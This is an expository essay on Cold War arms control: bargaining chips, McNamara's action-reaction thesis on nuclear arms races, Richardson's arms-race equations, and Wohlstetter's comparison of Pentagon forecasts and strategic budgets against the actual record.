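# When Bargaining Chips Provoke Counter-Buildups Instead of Concessions

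## What is a bargaining chip, and how can an adversary answer one?

A bargaining chip, in arms control and diplomacy, is a weapon or other measure that a government builds, keeps or threatens partly to trade it for a concession. American officials relied on the idea during the Cold War, especially in the nuclear arms talks that began with the Soviet Union in 1969. They argued that the Soviet Union would limit its weapons only if the United States had something to trade. Critics replied that Soviet leaders would respond to a new American weapon by building one of their own, leaving both countries with more weapons.

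The argument over bargaining chips has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, urges Washington to use them again, this time with Russia and China. American export controls raise a similar question. They restrict the sale to China of AI chips (the processors that train and run large AI models) and of the equipment for making them. China's government can bargain for relief from the controls, pay for its own factories, or do both at once. But the term has mostly been used about nuclear weapons, and the older debate is hard to follow without a few facts about them.

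### The weapons and the balance between them

The United States and the Soviet Union could send nuclear warheads across the world in three ways. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, mostly in underground silos. They arrive in about half an hour, but the other side knows where the silos are. Missiles on submarines are much harder to find, but in the 1970s they were less accurate. Bombers are slow, but commanders can call them back. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which President Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger had his staff prepare for a summit in Moscow, lists about 450 American B-52 bombers against some 190 Soviet heavy bombers. The United States had 656 missiles on 41 submarines, and the agreement up for signature allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The Soviet Union had more ICBMs, and bigger ones.

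The number of weapons each side had mattered less than how many would survive an attack. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early, and a country that thinks it can destroy the other side's weapons has a reason to try. If enough weapons on each side would survive to devastate the attacker, neither gains by attacking first. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, therefore wanted weapons "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption", as Michael Krepon recalled in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

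Two inventions threatened this arrangement. One was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets a single missile send several warheads to separate targets. Suppose that each side has 1,000 ICBMs with one warhead apiece, and that each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is sent against. An attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 800 missiles and has no ICBMs left, while the victim still has about 200. Now suppose that every missile carries three warheads. The attacker can do the same damage with 334 missiles and keep 666 in reserve, so striking first gives an advantage even though neither side has added a silo. According to Kissinger's office, MIRVs would raise the actual number of warheads on America's main ICBM force, the Minuteman, from about 1,100 to about 2,100. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, blamed the growing vulnerability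 of ICBMs on the combination of accurate missiles and multiple warheads, but added that enough of both arsenals would survive for deterrence to hold.

The other invention was the anti-ballistic missile system (ABM), which shoots down incoming warheads. A system able to stop 100 warheads would hardly matter against 1,000 but would matter a great deal against the 200 that the victim had left in the example above. It would work best for a country that had already struck first, so an adversary could take even a defence for part of a plan to strike first. The obvious remedy was to send more warheads than the defence could handle, and MIRVs were a convenient way to do so. Cooper reports that President Lyndon Johnson's administration pressed on with MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet defences. The extra warheads then put silos at risk.

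### From the ABM debate to the INF Treaty

The main dates are not in dispute, even between writers who disagree about what caused what.

- **1967.** In June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising; the National Security Archive keeps a photograph of the lunch. The Soviet side refused to limit them. Later that year McNamara announced a thin American ABM system against China, in the speech that made the action-reaction thesis famous: the claim that one side's weapons, or the expectation of them, cause the other side to build more.
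- **1969.** Nixon turned the system into Safeguard, which was to protect missile and bomber bases. The Senate kept it alive by one vote in August. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November.
- **1970.** The United States deployed its first MIRVs.
- **1972.** In Moscow the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which held each side to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and an interim freeze on offensive missiles. The freeze did not touch MIRVs.
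- **1979.** They signed a second SALT agreement, which the Senate never ratified. In December NATO, the American-led alliance, announced that it would station new American missiles in Europe unless talks on Soviet ones succeeded.
- **1983.** In March President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence. In November the American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.
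- **1985.** The talks resumed in March. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader the same month.
- **1987.** On 8 December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

### Three things under one name

Politicians have called very different things bargaining chips. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, considered the phrase more a label than a concept and used it for any forces that a government creates or keeps to draw on in negotiations. It helps to ask what the owner would do with the weapon if there were no talks.

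A pure bargaining chip is a weapon that its owner values only for what it will fetch in a trade and would otherwise scrap. Safeguard came close in its last years. Kissinger's office admitted in 1972 that Congress would never fund the full system and that the four-site version won support "only as a 'bargaining chip'". Hayes found an older case in the 1922 naval conference, where the United States traded away a huge shipbuilding programme that Congress was unlikely to fund at anything near its wartime scale.

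The difficulty with a pure bargaining chip is that an adversary will not make concessions to stop a weapon its owner does not want. The owner must therefore appear to want it, which means steady research, tests and speeches about the pressing need for it. Hayes described how money is then spent, officers and contractors build careers on the programme, and a circle of believers forms, so that when the time comes to trade, the government can no longer bear to give the weapon up. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, sees a contradiction in this strategy. Safeguard's defenders credit it both as proof of American commitment to missile defence and as something expendable, and she doubts that one weapon can be both. The contradiction may be less sharp than she suggests, because a government can want a weapon and still want a Soviet concession more. But the adversary has to believe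 both, which is hard to achieve.

More often the owner would build the weapon anyway, and talk of leverage serves to get it through Congress. A participant in the SALT negotiations called the bargaining-chip label "the surest sign of a weapon system in trouble" in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*, written while Congress was debating the MX, a large new ICBM with many warheads. He said supporters had presented virtually every strategic programme of the SALT decade as a bargaining chip at some point, and the Pentagon had then deployed all of them in quantity except ABMs. He was arguing against the MX, so his tally deserves some caution, but Woolf reaches a similar judgment on that missile. She finds no evidence that the Reagan administration meant to cancel it, and the United States agreed to give it up only in 1993, when the Pentagon had largely lost interest. In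 a few cases a weapon's supporters rejected the label. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argued that no conceivable Soviet offer could justify giving up SDI or even delaying it.

A third possibility is that the weapon has not been built yet. In 1979, NATO threatened to deploy almost 600 American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless negotiation made them unnecessary. Such a threat costs little at first and gives the adversary something to prevent, but the adversary may wait to see whether it is carried out. Woolf points out that NATO also said it needed to modernise its missiles even if the Soviet Union accepted limits, so it wanted the weapons for their own sake as well as for bargaining.

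A weapon can be called a "leverage weapon" if its builders justified it at least partly as a bargaining chip, whatever their private intentions. Soviet planners could not know those intentions. They saw a budget, some test flights and a Congress that might or might not fund the weapon. Because a new missile took years to develop, they had to prepare a response before they knew whether the Americans were bluffing.

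### What the adversary can do

An adversary that faces a leverage weapon can **concede** by accepting limits on its own forces, or dropping a demand, if the owner cancels or restricts the weapon in return. To concede, it must believe that the owner would otherwise field the weapon, that the weapon would hurt the adversary, and that the owner will keep the bargain.

An adversary can **match** the weapon by building the same kind of system, which is a symmetric response. The Soviet Union fielded MIRVs five years after the United States did, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was responding to the American ones.

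An adversary can **offset** the weapon, an asymmetric response that defeats it by different and usually cheaper means. Extra warheads, for example, can offset a missile defence. In 1972, Kissinger's office worried that the Soviet Union could offset the Safeguard missile defence by deploying more offensive and defensive missiles of its own. If the offset is much cheaper than the weapon, the pressure falls mainly on the country that meant to apply it.

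An adversary can also **ignore** the weapon and wait. Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at SALT, feared that Soviet leaders followed American politics closely enough to stall until Congress cut the funding, according to his biography *America's Cold Warrior* (Cornell University Press). Woolf similarly suspects that they may have discounted Safeguard's value as a bargaining chip after the one-vote margin in the Senate.

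Matching and offsetting are both forms of counter-buildup, new capability that an adversary acquires because of the other side's weapon or measure. An adversary can build up and still make a deal. Woolf notes that the Soviet Union expanded some of its forces while it agreed to limit others and sought limits on American ones. Hayes argued that an adversary must build in order to bargain. If both governments insist on ending up equal, the one that trades a real programme for a mere bargaining chip ends up behind, so each needs bargaining chips of its own to cancel the other's. On that view, an adversary's buildup is weak evidence of whether it will eventually trade.

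### Two expectations, and why dates do not settle them

People who favour leverage expect pressure to produce concessions. In Cooper's version, an adversary compares the treaty on offer with what it expects to get without one. A country that is winning an arms race has no reason to stop, but a treaty starts to look attractive once it sees that the race will end in a draw. If he is right, concessions should follow credible programmes, concern the very weapons under pressure, and stop when American resolve weakens. His best evidence is that the two governments switched sides on a nuclear freeze. In 1967 the United States had more weapons and proposed a freeze, which Moscow rejected. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead in offensive forces and favoured a freeze, while the United States opposed one.

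That episode shows that each government's stance followed its advantage, but not that being behind makes a government concede. By Cooper's own account, Moscow refused the 1967 freeze because it was trying to catch up.

The rival view is that pressure leads an adversary to build weapons in response. If so, we should find new Soviet programmes that would not have existed without the American ones, and treaties that cancel unwanted projects but leave the main forces alone or growing. The warhead totals appear to support this view. Miller reports that between 1971 and 1980, with talks going on for most of the decade, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled. Schelling complained in the mid-1980s that it often looked "as if it is the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race".

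Yet Miller attributed the disappointing treaties mostly to domestic politics. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the 1972 agreements on condition that the administration back a broad programme of new strategic weapons. Some of the American growth therefore came from securing support for a treaty at home. Soviet politics may have worked similarly, though Miller thought too little was known to say.

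Both expectations are claims about causes. Calling a Soviet missile a reaction means that without the American weapon, the Soviet Union would have built it later, in smaller numbers, or not at all. Crediting American pressure with a treaty is the same sort of claim. As Woolf observes, nobody can rerun the 1970s without Safeguard, and Cooper, who reads the record the other way, concedes that assessing causality is complicated. The INF case leaves room for both readings. Cooper points out that Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived and came back as the deployment neared completion, while Woolf notes that Gorbachev came to power in the same two years.

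Woolf also objects that advocates of leverage usually start from a successful treaty and look back for earlier military spending to credit. The same objection applies to anyone who starts from a Soviet missile and looks back for an American one to explain it. Weapons take so long to develop that the missile that appeared second may have been started first. But a Soviet programme that began before its American counterpart does not refute the action-reaction thesis, because the thesis also covers reactions to expected weapons.

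## What did McNamara mean by the action-reaction phenomenon?

Robert McNamara's action-reaction thesis covered expected weapons from the start. On 18 September 1967 he told news editors and publishers in San Francisco that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other's nuclear plans, whatever either government intended. Actions by one side, "or even realistically potential actions", would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and this action-reaction phenomenon fuelled the arms race. Krepon, who quoted the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), thought it the best definition of the idea. McNamara justified the strong word "necessarily" by arguing that two cautious governments could hardly avoid a race that neither wanted.

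### How caution on both sides produces a race

McNamara (1967), *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, begins with the basic requirement of "assured destruction", the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. By McNamara's figures, 400 American weapons of about a megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Most of the extra weapons were insurance, and his account of the arms race largely explains why each side builds so many.

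One reason is that a new missile took years to develop and evidence of the other side's plans arrived late, so a government that waited for proof would respond late. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara warned that the United States might not see some new Soviet programmes until about three years before the Soviet Union fielded them in significant numbers. Poseidon, the new American submarine missile, was already in development in 1966 but would not be ready until the summer of 1970.

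Intelligence could also be ambiguous about defences already under construction. The same memorandum describes two Soviet programmes, one of which was probably a missile defence around Moscow, with 16 to 32 launchers expected by 1967 or 1968. The other, near Leningrad and across the European part of the country, might have been meant to stop missiles, bombers or both. It turned out to be a bomber defence, but until that was clear American planners had to allow for a missile defence covering much of the Soviet Union.

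McNamara's rule for such cases was to assume the "worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that American and Soviet planners have no wish to attack, but each side wants 200 of its ICBMs to survive an attack by the other. Each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If the Americans expect 300 Soviet missiles, they need 440 of their own, because they would lose 240. But if the Soviet Union could plausibly build 800, a careful American planner buys 840. A Soviet planner facing 840 American missiles then needs 872. Because he has the same trouble with lead times, he must also allow for what the Americans might add next, which raises his figure again.

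McNamara said that this had already happened. When he took over the Pentagon in 1961, the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but had the factories to build many more. The United States had no evidence that it planned to do so but could not rule it out, so the Kennedy administration greatly expanded the Minuteman and Polaris missile forces. The Soviet build-up they were meant to guard against did not come in those years. The United States ended up with three or four times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union, which McNamara described as more than he had planned and more than the country needed. He defended the decision based on the information available in 1961, but he thought it must have affected Soviet plans.

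McNamara's account has two weak points. First, his evidence was about American decisions, and he inferred the Soviet reaction without showing it. Wohlstetter (1974) went further and disputed whether Pentagon forecasts had overstated Soviet forces at all. Second, the account fits poorly with McNamara's own earlier advice. On 5 December 1962 he advised President John F. Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it", because he was unwilling to risk having too few. That is a much looser standard than covering the worst plausible case. Better intelligence would have lowered the estimate, but he would still have doubled it.

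In the speech, McNamara also described a second, separate pressure, a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. If a weapon works well, he said, people in many places push to buy far more of it than prudence requires. This pressure comes from inside a country and would operate even if the adversary built nothing. By his own account, then, not everything in the American arsenal was a reaction to the Soviet Union. Arms Control Wonk reports that McNamara's failure to hold down the armed services' requests did much to wear him out.

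### A speech against missile defence that announced one

McNamara used the argument mainly to oppose a heavy ABM system, one built to protect American cities from a full Soviet attack. In the text released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1967), he said the Soviet Union would be "strongly motivated" to add enough offensive missiles to cancel the advantage. If Soviet leaders relied on being able to land a certain number of warheads and the new defence could stop 500, they would add at least 500. They would probably add more, since they could not know how well the defence would work.

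Both countries would then have spent a great deal to end up where they began. Wilson (1967), in the Washington Post report *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*, quoted McNamara as calling it futile to spend "$4 billion, $40 billion or $400 billion" for that result. McNamara had made the same case privately in another draft memorandum to Johnson, arguing that an American defence of the cities would force the Soviet Union to react.

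This was a prediction about Soviet behaviour, but American behaviour was fair evidence for it. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and McNamara told the editors there was no reason for alarm, because American forces could still get through. He put the money into offensive weapons instead, including the Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles with their multiple warheads. If the United States offset a modest Soviet defence in this way, it was reasonable to expect the Soviet Union to offset a large American one.

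Then he announced that the United States would build a missile defence after all. It would be a light system, costing about $5 billion, to defend against China, which he expected to have its first few ICBMs in the early 1970s. In the Washington Star report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, Gwertzman (1967) noted that nearly three-quarters of the speech was about other subjects. McNamara called the grounds for building the system "marginal". He said it would guard against an irrational Chinese attack, add some protection for the Minuteman silos, and perhaps stop a missile launched by accident. He also hoped it would reassure Asian countries that the United States would resist Chinese nuclear blackmail, so that they would feel less need for their own nuclear weapons.

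Eight months earlier, McNamara had told Congress that there was no hurry, because China would need longer to build its missiles than the United States would need to build a defence. Chinese nuclear tests had since gone faster than expected, but domestic pressure explains the decision to deploy at least as much. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, and that he still thought deployment was wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff unanimously wanted a bigger system, at either $10 billion or $20 billion. According to the National Security Archive, the administration gave way to them and to hawks in Congress, and McNamara stressed the Chinese threat because he did not want to speed up the arms race with the Soviet Union.

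Announcing the system this way did not remove the difficulty. In August, Rostow (1967) pointed out in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the "Chinese-oriented" defence would also give the Minuteman silos significant protection against a Soviet attack. McNamara did not think that a light system would upset the balance, and he promised to resist turning it into a heavy one. But Soviet planners had no reason to rely on his promise. A country that had built the radars and factories for a light defence could expand it sooner than a country starting from nothing. By McNamara's rule that governments react to "realistically potential actions", Soviet planners ought to have prepared for the heavy system from the day he announced the light one.

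Some people already valued the system for its possible use in negotiations. An expert at the Rand Corporation, quoted in Time's *Defense*, thought the decision was more diplomatic than defensive. "We were missing a card," he said. "This is it." Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, opposed a heavy defence because it might start a new round of the arms race, but he approved of the light one as a possible prelude to talks. Officials later defended the system's successor, Safeguard, in much the same way.

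### Rathjens and the link between defence and multiple warheads

George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had worked at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took up the thesis in *Scientific American* in April 1969. The Nixon administration had just proposed Safeguard, and both countries were working on multiple warheads. In *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, Rathjens (1969) warned that recent decisions in Washington and Moscow could upset the strategic balance and leave both countries less secure.

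McNamara had mostly treated uncertainty as a condition that planners must live with, but Rathjens wanted to reduce it. He called a reduction in uncertainty about the adversary's intentions and capabilities a "sine qua non" of curtailing the arms race, and wanted to break the "action-reaction chains" that seemed to drive it. He also thought that reactions tended to come too early or go too far. That follows from the worst-case rule, since a planner who must act before the evidence is available will sometimes respond to a weapon that the other side never builds.

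McNamara was most worried about combining ABMs with MIRVs. Time's *The ABM* reported his argument that deploying both would destabilise the balance. The extra warheads an adversary adds to get past a defence also threaten the defender's silos. The defender may then want a bigger defence to protect its missiles, which gives the adversary a reason to add still more warheads. MIRVs also increase uncertainty, because satellites can count silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside.

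So timing matters a good deal. Before either country has deployed such systems, each can react only to the other's plans, and an agreement can still stop the sequence. Early in 1969 Rathjens said, as quoted in Time's *Kissinger*, that the two countries had a better chance than they were likely to get again to avoid or moderate "another spiral". By the same logic, one country could slow the race by holding back on its own. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) found no empirical evidence that American restraint had ever had this effect.

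### Richardson's equations

Long before nuclear weapons, the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had written down a mathematical version of the same idea. He was a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, and he wanted to understand the arms race that came before it. His model has two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is one country's level of arms and y is its rival's. The rates at which those levels change are dx/dt and dy/dt. The other symbols describe how each country behaves.

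- **k and l** measure reaction. The larger k is, the faster the first country builds in answer to its rival's arms, and l does the same for the rival.
- **a and b** measure restraint. Arms are expensive to maintain, so the more a country already has, the more the cost holds it back.
- **g and h** stand for whatever pushes a country to arm regardless of what the other has. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind, and McNamara's "mad momentum" could go here as well.

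The race settles when both rates of change are zero. If g and h are positive, it settles at a finite level only if ab > kl, meaning the product of the two countries' restraint terms is greater than the product of their reaction terms. The first country then ends up at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and its rival at (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, both countries settle at 20. Now suppose the first country's government comes under pressure to arm and g rises from 10 to 16. If the rival did nothing, the first country would settle at 26. But the rival responds to 26 by moving to 23, the first country responds by moving to 27.5, and the steps get smaller until the two settle at 28 and 24. The first country has added 8 units of arms but leads by only 4.

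The same arithmetic applies to reductions. If g falls from 10 to 4, the first country settles at 12 and its rival, whose own motives have not changed, comes down from 20 to 16. This is the simplest form of the case for restraint, and it depends on l being greater than zero, because a rival that ignores the first country's arms will not reduce its own in response.

If k and l are both 1.2 and the other values are the same as at the start, kl is 1.44, which is more than ab. At 20 units each, both countries are adding arms at a rate of 14. At 100 each, the rate is 30. The race keeps speeding up and has no stable level, so something outside the equations has to end it, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or a war. The race can still settle if only one country reacts strongly. If k is 1.2 but l is only 0.5, it settles at 55 and 37.5, because the second country's weak reaction is enough to offset the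 first's strong one.

The silo example fits the same equations. A planner who wants 200 surviving missiles, and expects each enemy missile to destroy 0.8 of a silo on average, wants 0.8y + 200 missiles, where y is the number of enemy missiles. If both sides plan like this, they settle at 1,000 each. If every missile carries three warheads, each aimed at its own silo, it threatens 2.4 silos. The reaction terms are then far greater than one, and each side's requirement keeps raising the other's, at least as long as there are separate silos left to aim at. That supports Rathjens's fear that MIRVs could turn a race that levels off into one that doesn't.

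The model is much cruder than McNamara's argument. It represents each country's arms as a single number, so it does not distinguish a missile defence from a submarine. Its countries also react to arms that exist, whereas McNamara's planners react to arms that might exist in five years. To fit his thesis, y has to stand for a forecast of arms, and fearful forecasts can produce a race even when very few weapons exist.

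Rising totals also don't show that either country is reacting to the other. Two countries that ignored each other (k = l = 0) would also settle at 28 and 24 if g were 28 and h were 24. This is one reason researchers need more than two rising lines on a graph to test the model statistically.

### What this means for a weapon built to be traded

In Richardson's model, a government that starts building a weapon for bargaining leverage raises its own g, and the adversary then arms more, by an amount that depends on l. As long as l is positive, a rise in x never makes y fall, so anyone who treats the equations as a full description of Soviet behavior has ruled out a concession before looking at the evidence.

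Paul Warnke, who became President Jimmy Carter's arms control director and chief SALT negotiator, argued that acquiring unnecessary weapons to gain bargaining strength would bring only a comparable Soviet response. He said this would make the talks "a spur to the arms race rather than a medium for reciprocal restraint".

McNamara's version makes the problem worse in one respect, because it includes weapons that a government has only planned. An adversary concedes only if it believes the weapon is coming, and the same belief sets off a worst-case reaction. The owner may intend to cancel the weapon once it has a treaty, but by then money is going to Soviet design bureaus and factories that will not welcome a cancellation. Even if the trade goes through and g returns to 10, both countries in Richardson's model only drift back towards 20 each, where they were before.

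The thesis leaves out offers to limit arms. The United States uses a weapon as leverage by threatening to build it unless the Soviet Union accepts a limit, but in the equations a country responds only to arms, not to proposals about them. The same numbers still show why it might accept one. Suppose Soviet leaders expect the race to end at 28 for the Americans and 24 for themselves, and Washington offers to stop at 20 each. They would spend less and would no longer be behind. The offer is attractive if they believe the United States will otherwise build the weapon, but if they think Congress will cancel it, they can wait and get 20 each without signing anything. They may also start building while they decide, since the talks could fail.

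McNamara did not think that action and reaction made bargaining hopeless. He wanted an agreement because he expected each side to cancel out the other's efforts, and he told the San Francisco audience that the light ABM system made an agreement no "less urgent or desirable". His argument gives a reason to expect a counter-buildup when one government builds a weapon for leverage, but it leaves open whether the adversary will also trade.

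## What did Wohlstetter find when he checked the thesis against the record?

McNamara's account of the arms race depends on his claim that American planners had allowed for a larger Soviet force than the one that appeared. By the early 1970s, many writers on arms control believed that the Pentagon habitually overestimated Soviet forces and that this drove the race. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at the Rand Corporation in the 1950s, checked the forecasts and found that they had been too low for most of a decade.

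Wohlstetter published two articles on the subject in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He accepted that rival governments pay attention to each other's forces, but he objected to a stronger doctrine, in which mistaken fears push spending up at an accelerating rate until war becomes likely. He was a partisan in this argument, since he had argued in 1969 for defending American strategic forces, and his prose is often scornful. But he published the data behind his tables in a longer version, so critics could check his work.

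### Fifty-one forecasts

Each year the Secretary of Defense gave Congress a posture statement, a report on the forces he wanted and the Soviet forces they would have to face. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter compared the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the statements from 1962 to 1972 with the numbers American officials later counted. He stopped at mid-1972, the last date he could check. He left out short-range forecasts that covered little more than launchers already under construction, since those required no guess about Soviet plans. This left 51 forecasts.

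Wohlstetter had good reasons for using the posture statements instead of intelligence reports. In them, the Secretary gave definite numbers and dates and used the forecasts to justify his programmes. He also told Congress that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the national intelligence estimates. If exaggerated threats were driving American spending, they should have appeared in those statements.

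In February 1962, for example, the Pentagon forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967. It had about 570, which was within the range but 70 above the midpoint. This was one of the better forecasts. In a 1976 essay, Wohlstetter found that the Pentagon's forecasts for mid-1967 became less accurate as the date approached. The midpoint of the 1964 forecast was 120 too low, and the 1965 forecast was even further off. The essay is reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by him and his wife Roberta.

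Across all 51 forecasts, the bottom of the range never exceeded the actual number. The midpoint and the top did so only occasionally:

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Top of range too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
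| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles in each forecast already existed or were under construction when the Secretary made it. Wohlstetter therefore also compared the growth the Pentagon expected with the actual growth. On average, the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBM launchers as the midpoint of the forecast increase, and twice as many submarine-launched missiles.

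Michael Nacht, replying in *Foreign Policy* in 1975, measured the forecasts by totals rather than growth. Wohlstetter answered with a made-up forecaster who predicts every year that an adversary will add 10 launchers, while the adversary adds 100. After one year the forecast total is 10 and the actual total is 100. In the tenth year the forecaster knows about the 900 launchers already built and predicts 910, against an actual 1,000. His score has improved from 10 percent to 91 percent, although he has missed by 90 launchers every year and learned nothing. When Wohlstetter measured the real ICBM forecasts by growth, they fell short by an average of about 80 silos for each year they looked ahead, and the errors tended to grow over the 1960s.

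Part of the explanation for the low forecasts was embarrassment over the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in ICBMs that Americans had expected around 1960 and that never appeared. McNamara reminded Congress of those overestimates in January 1964, then gave the forecast that turned out 120 too low. Many Americans also supposed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. About 200 ICBMs would do that, and the Soviet Union had roughly 200 in 1964 and 1965. McNamara said in 1965 that he saw no sign that it wanted a force as large as the American one. When it kept building, people said it wanted only to catch up, and they still said so as it passed the United States. Even the Air Force, which had given the highest estimates in the early 1960s, had accepted the official forecast by the autumn of 1967, just after a year in which the Soviet Union added 380 launchers.

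Wohlstetter's evidence has two limits. His series begins in 1962, just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the years when the overestimates were worst. He replied that American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as it overestimated the ICBMs, but fear of the ICBMs led to the larger American missile force. The 51 forecasts are also far from independent. All 11 ICBM forecasts concern the same Soviet build-up, so one unexpected decision in Moscow could have made most of them wrong. Still, the results are lopsided enough to refute the claim that the Pentagon regularly overestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy.

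### Falling budgets

Wohlstetter's sequel, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen, when it should have risen if planners had been overreacting to imaginary Soviet missiles. In 1974 dollars, the strategic budget plateaued from 1956 to 1961, exceeding $19 billion in three of those years, then fell by an average of about 8 percent a year to $6.77 billion in 1974. Inflation hid some of the decline, but the budget fell even in current dollars, from $11.5 billion in 1961.

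He thought people had missed this because they noticed when weapons entered service but not when they left it. In 1956 the United States had nearly 1,500 B-47 medium bombers, all of which had since gone. Its air defence force had shrunk from over 8,000 aircraft and missile launchers in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972. Wohlstetter's budget figures left out overhead, such as intelligence and communications, but when he added it using a Brookings Institution formula, the 1962 budget was still nearly double that of 1976.

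By Wohlstetter's preferred measure, equivalent megatonnage, the American arsenal had also lost nearly half its destructive power between 1960 and 1972. A bomb with eight times the explosive power does not destroy eight times the area, because much of its energy is wasted close to the target. The measure therefore raises each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, so one eight-megaton bomb counts as 4 and eight one-megaton bombs count as 8. The number of offensive warheads grew by about half over roughly the same period, but their average yield fell by more than three-quarters.

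Wohlstetter credited new technology with much of the improvement. Hydrogen bomb technology made small warheads lighter and cheaper, though people had expected it to bring ever bigger explosions. The small warheads could go on missiles in silos and submarines, which were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than the bombers of the 1950s, which sat at a few unprotected bases. Presidents therefore had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, and locking devices made it harder for a local commander to arm a weapon without permission. Samuel Huntington had argued in 1958 that a government able to improve its weapons can shift its spending instead of simply buying more, so a treaty against improvements might set off a race in numbers. Wohlstetter thought American experience supported this argument.

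This is good evidence against a spending spiral, but weaker evidence on whether the United States looked threatening from Moscow. American missile forces expanded greatly in the 1960s, while the total budget fell because the government was retiring bombers and air defences that were expensive to run. A Soviet planner worried about his silos had more reason to count the new missiles than the retired aircraft. Wohlstetter's counts of warheads and megatons also stop in 1972, so they miss most of the doubling of American warheads in the 1970s.

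Projected American spending may have alarmed Soviet planners more than actual budgets did. Wohlstetter pointed out that Brookings projected a steep rise in strategic spending year after year, while the actual budget kept falling. He wanted to show how Americans had deceived themselves, but Soviet planners could read the same projections. If McNamara was right that governments react to what an adversary might do, the projected build-ups could have provoked a response even though they never took place.

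Wohlstetter also described a reaction without calling it one. He explained the American move from bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles as mainly a response to the growth of Soviet air defences. The response was asymmetric, since the Soviet Union built a defence and the United States found a way round it that was cheaper and less destructive in total. This contradicts the idea of an accelerating race but fits the claim that one side's weapons prompt new weapons on the other. An adversary can answer a leverage weapon in the same way, with a counter-buildup that does not appear in its total spending.

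### When a bigger threat draws a smaller response

Wohlstetter also objected to the reasoning behind the thesis. A government that overestimates a threat need not respond by building more, because if the threat looks large enough, trying to counter it may seem hopeless. McNamara had argued against a heavy missile defence because he expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm it, so an expected Soviet build-up led the United States to do less.

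Underestimating a threat can also encourage a large response. In the early 1950s American planners assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not arrive before the late 1960s and that hydrogen bombs would make little difference. On that basis the United States spent heavily on defending the continent against bombers. Wohlstetter thought the programme might have looked futile if the planners had foreseen what was coming.

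He mocked a 1958 study by the National Planning Association, a research group, for ignoring such limits. In the study's scenario, the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might then build half a million missiles to destroy the Soviet ones. Wohlstetter noted that, at the prices of the time, those half-million missiles would have cost more than the American national product. Governments want other things besides missiles, so they stop building long before that point. Richardson's restraint terms account for this only roughly.

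Defenders of the thesis could reply that deciding not to build is also a reaction. Wohlstetter's answer was that if "reaction" covers spending more, spending less and spending the same, the action-reaction phenomenon becomes "a portentous tautology". The point is fair, and anyone testing the thesis has to say in advance what would count against it. But his own account has a similar problem. He wrote that an overestimate might discourage or stimulate a response, depending on what a government would have to sacrifice, and he gave no rule for predicting which.

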